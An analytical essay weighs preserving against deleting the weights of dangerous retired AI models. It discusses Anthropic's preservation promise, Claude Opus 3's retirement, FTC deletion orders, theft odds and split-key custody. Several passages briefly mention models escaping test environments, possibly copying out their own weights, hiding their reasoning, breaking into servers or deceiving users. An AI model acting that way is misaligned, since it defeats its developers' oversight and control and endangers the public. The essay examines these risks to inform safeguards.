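Research is probably the strongest of the four when a model has done something dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access to the company's long-task model after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, then used the failures to build new tests. Records of the failures might have been enough for some of that work, but researchers need the old model to check whether a new test would have caught it. Kelley's rule for weapons inspectors, that nobody should destroy evidence before someone has analysed it, fits this case well.

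The promise, though, covers only models that Anthropic has released or used significantly. The company could keep its promise and still delete a model that it had trained, found dangerous in testing and shelved straight away.

### Claude Opus 3

On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full retirement process the company had promised. As part of that process, staff interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses. Anthropic had tried such an interview earlier with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a model.

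Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that this time the company went beyond preserving the model and kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. In the interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

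It is hard to know how much the interviews reveal. Anthropic concedes that the setting can bias the answers. Some regular users thought Sonnet 3.6 would have been far less neutral with an interviewer from outside the company. Mowshowitz doubts that either version is the real one, because a model adapts to whoever is asking. He suggests collecting many conversations in different settings.

Anthropic has not promised continued access to every model. Storing a model's file is cheap, but the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number. Mowshowitz says the company must keep each old model working with its changing systems, and either hold computers ready for it or make users wait while it starts up. Opus 3 was also an easy choice for continued access because it dates from March 2024 and nobody had shelved it as dangerous. It remains unclear how Anthropic would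 treat a retired model that was both popular and dangerous.

### If the company ends

A promise that lasts for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" doesn't cover what happens to the weights if the company fails. They would be among its most valuable assets, and creditors would presumably want to sell them. The buyer might be less careful than Anthropic or have no interest in old models.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could commit now to having others take custody of the weights until they are safe to release. He rejects several people's simpler suggestion that it just publish the weights of retired models, because that would give away trade secrets and he is not convinced it would be good for the models. A more basic objection to publishing a dangerous model's weights is that it would do all the harm a theft could.

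A custodian would need money, guards and a reason to keep protecting the model for decades. It would also need the software that runs the model, because the weights are little use without it. A national laboratory or an archive could probably manage this, but a government custodian might want to use the model. One argument for deletion is that somebody will eventually use a model that has been kept.

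### The case for deleting

Häggström agrees that Anthropic's reasons make a considerable case for keeping models, but thinks it fails when the danger is great enough. He imagines people discovering that a model already in use for some time is extremely good at, say, designing biological weapons. Anthropic would have to switch it off at once. He argues that it should not then keep the weights, because an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or "one of its cousins" might copy them out. Since he finds this situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

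Part of this scenario became more believable in 2026, when several companies' models escaped their test environments. But escaping is still far from stealing one's own weights, which are very large files. The conclusion is also stronger than the argument supports, since Anthropic could have met the objection by adding an exception for models it cannot guard.

Anthropic had already promised something like that in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. If a model needed stronger protection than the company could provide immediately, it would first look for a stopgap, such as storing the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". The company expected this to happen rarely if ever. It did not mention this commitment when it promised in November to preserve its models,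 and for nearly four months it was publicly committed to both preservation and, if necessary, deletion.

Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no promise to delete anything. The company justified the rewrite by saying that risk depends on what all developers do, and that if the careful ones stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing but a less convincing one against deletion, because destroying a model that nobody else can match protects people from anyone who might steal it, whatever competitors do. The old clause was also right to make deletion depend on whether the company could guard the model, which matters more here than how dangerous the model is.

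A second argument for deletion is that a model that is kept has to be guarded indefinitely. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that today's safeguards will be easy to get past in 2035, while some of the knowledge in today's models, especially about biology, will be just as deadly. This is true of open weights, but only partly true of an old model that a company still runs, because the company can put newer filters around it. Safeguards hardly matter for a model in storage, since a thief could remove them, so the company has to keep improving its storage security instead. It would have to do that anyway to protect its newer models, so storing one more adds little expense.

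Finally, a company that promises to keep a dangerous model's weights safe still has them, so someone who takes over the company, or a government that can give it orders, may use the model that the present managers shelved.

### How much theft would deletion prevent?

A theft matters most before others have an equally capable model. Suppose a stored model has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year (an invented figure). If an open-weight model of equal ability appears after seven months, the top of the range of lags that Britain's AI Security Institute measured for hacking, the chance of a theft before then is about 2.9 per cent. If it takes two years, the chance is about 9.8 per cent. If nobody ever matches the model, the chance over twenty years is about 64 per cent.

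If rivals are close behind, deletion therefore has to happen early. In the seven-month case, if a company takes six months to decide, deletion has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of preventing a theft that matters. But investigators most need the model in those first months, because they are still working out what it did and why.

The calculation leaves out cases in which the danger comes from the model's own behavior, such as deceiving its users. A thief who wants a hacking tool gains nothing from that behavior, and a model that stays switched off can't deceive anyone. Deleting it adds protection only against somebody switching it on again.

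### What deletion leaves behind

A company that deletes a model can make another, because it still has the training data, the code, the computers and the people who built it. This hardly helps an outside thief, because most thieves could not train a leading model even with the instructions. But the company's next board, or a government that can give the board orders, could have the model rebuilt, which would take months and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a real obstacle, but a weak one for a state that badly wants the model, and it gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper.

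The company could delete the data and the code too, but it uses them for its other models. OpenAI planned to keep the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, which means it could skip the longest stage of training if it wanted to make something similar.

If a company deleted a model and trained a replacement, the new model would be similar but not identical. Training involves chance, and small differences in the data or its order change the result. The company could regain the same level of skill without getting back the particular model that hid its reasoning or broke into another company's servers. Deletion would therefore destroy the individual model that researchers, attached users and anyone worried about model welfare would want to keep, while leaving the company able to rebuild the capability that supporters of deletion fear.

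### What US regulators have ordered

The first government orders to delete AI models came in privacy cases. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Everalbum, a company whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the app had switched on face recognition automatically for most users, and that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

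All five commissioners agreed to the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, called it an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built or improved with improperly obtained data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). Rebecca Slaughter, the acting chair, compared the new remedy to making a company give up money it had earned through deceptive marketing, as another law firm, Weil (2021), reports. The aim was to take away a benefit, so it did not matter much whether Everalbum could build another face recognition system, as long as it used photos it was entitled to use.

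The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. Within 90 days it also had to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric information it had collected from users of its Ever app. It had to send the FTC a sworn written statement for each deletion and, after a year, a sworn report on its compliance with the whole order.

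The order made an exception for anything the law required Everalbum to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to list what it was keeping and the legal obligation that applied. Within 30 days of that obligation ending, it had to delete the material and swear that it had done so. An AI company that needs to preserve a model for an investigation could copy this rule almost word for word.

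The FTC's order also binds Everalbum's successors, normally runs for twenty years, and requires the company to report any merger, sale or bankruptcy filing within 14 days. FTC staff can demand records, interview employees who consent, and pose as customers. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models includes no comparable provisions.

But the FTC did not require an outsider to watch the deletion or search for other copies. It relied on the company's sworn statement and the threat of punishment for lying. That is probably adequate for an ordinary business, because its managers would be risking prison to save a product they could rebuild with users' consent. It would be much less reassuring if the model were worth billions of dollars or a government wanted a copy.

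### Why nobody can check

Inspectors can't account for weights as they did for South Africa's uranium, because copying a model leaves nothing missing.

A leading model also exists in many places by the time anyone considers deleting it. Its developer has backups, versions saved partway through training, variants that staff have adjusted for particular jobs, and copies on the machines that serve customers. Cloud companies and outside testers may have copies too. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy once somebody finds it, but a copy with one number changed has a different fingerprint and works just as well.

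The most useful evidence would come from records made before the decision to delete. If a company had logged every copy from the start of training and limited how much data could leave its network, an inspector could check that each copy on the list was gone. This works only if the log is complete, and the company keeps the log itself while having an interest in being believed. Employees who can safely report a hidden copy would help, as the officer who spoke up about the CIA's toxin did. Inspectors could also look at how a company uses its computers, since running a large model takes many specialised processors, but they would miss a copy that nobody is running.

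A company that deletes a dangerous model in private therefore can't expect many people to believe it, as Iraq found when it destroyed its weapons in secret. Deleting the model could still be worthwhile, because a deleted model can't be stolen, whether or not anyone believes it is gone.

### Between keeping and deleting

A commenter on Häggström's essay proposed moving a dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed date, and then permanently deleting it. This is better than deleting the model immediately or keeping it indefinitely, though each part of the proposal needs work.

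Storing a model offline blocks theft over the internet and makes it much harder for the model to escape. It does little to stop staff who can enter the room. Research would also be slower, because the site would need enough processors of its own to run the model. Anthropic could store one of its models this way and still keep its promise, which requires it to preserve the weights but not to run them.

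Split custody deals better with insiders. The company encrypts the weights and uses a standard cryptographic method to divide the key among, say, five holders, so that any three can unlock the model but two cannot. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of letting a thief have their part, independently of the others. A thief then has about a 0.9 per cent chance of getting three parts, compared with a 10 per cent chance of getting the whole key if one holder has it. The chance of losing the model by accident is equally low if each holder has a 10 per cent chance of mislaying their part. Requiring all five parts would make theft almost impossible, but there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one part went missing and nobody could ever unlock the model.

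Splitting the key also makes deletion easier to believe. Once three of the five holders destroy their parts, the other two can't unlock the model even if they cheat. With virus stocks, every holder has to destroy their share. The holders should not all answer to the same company or government, or one order could reunite the key. Placing parts abroad might be difficult under American export rules, given that the June order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The scheme protects only the encrypted copy, so it doesn't stop anyone who kept an unencrypted one from when the model was running.

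With a fixed date for deletion, the custodians would destroy the model unless somebody made a case for keeping it. The opposite default has preserved the smallpox stocks. Investigators would have to write down their questions at the start and either finish by the date or explain publicly why they needed longer.

The review should also ask whether anyone has released an equally capable model in the meantime. If so, deletion would protect people from very little, and the company might as well keep the weights for research. If not, a theft would be as dangerous as ever, and the case for deleting on time is strong. But a model that nobody has matched would also be worth most to the company, so the company should not decide on an extension alone.
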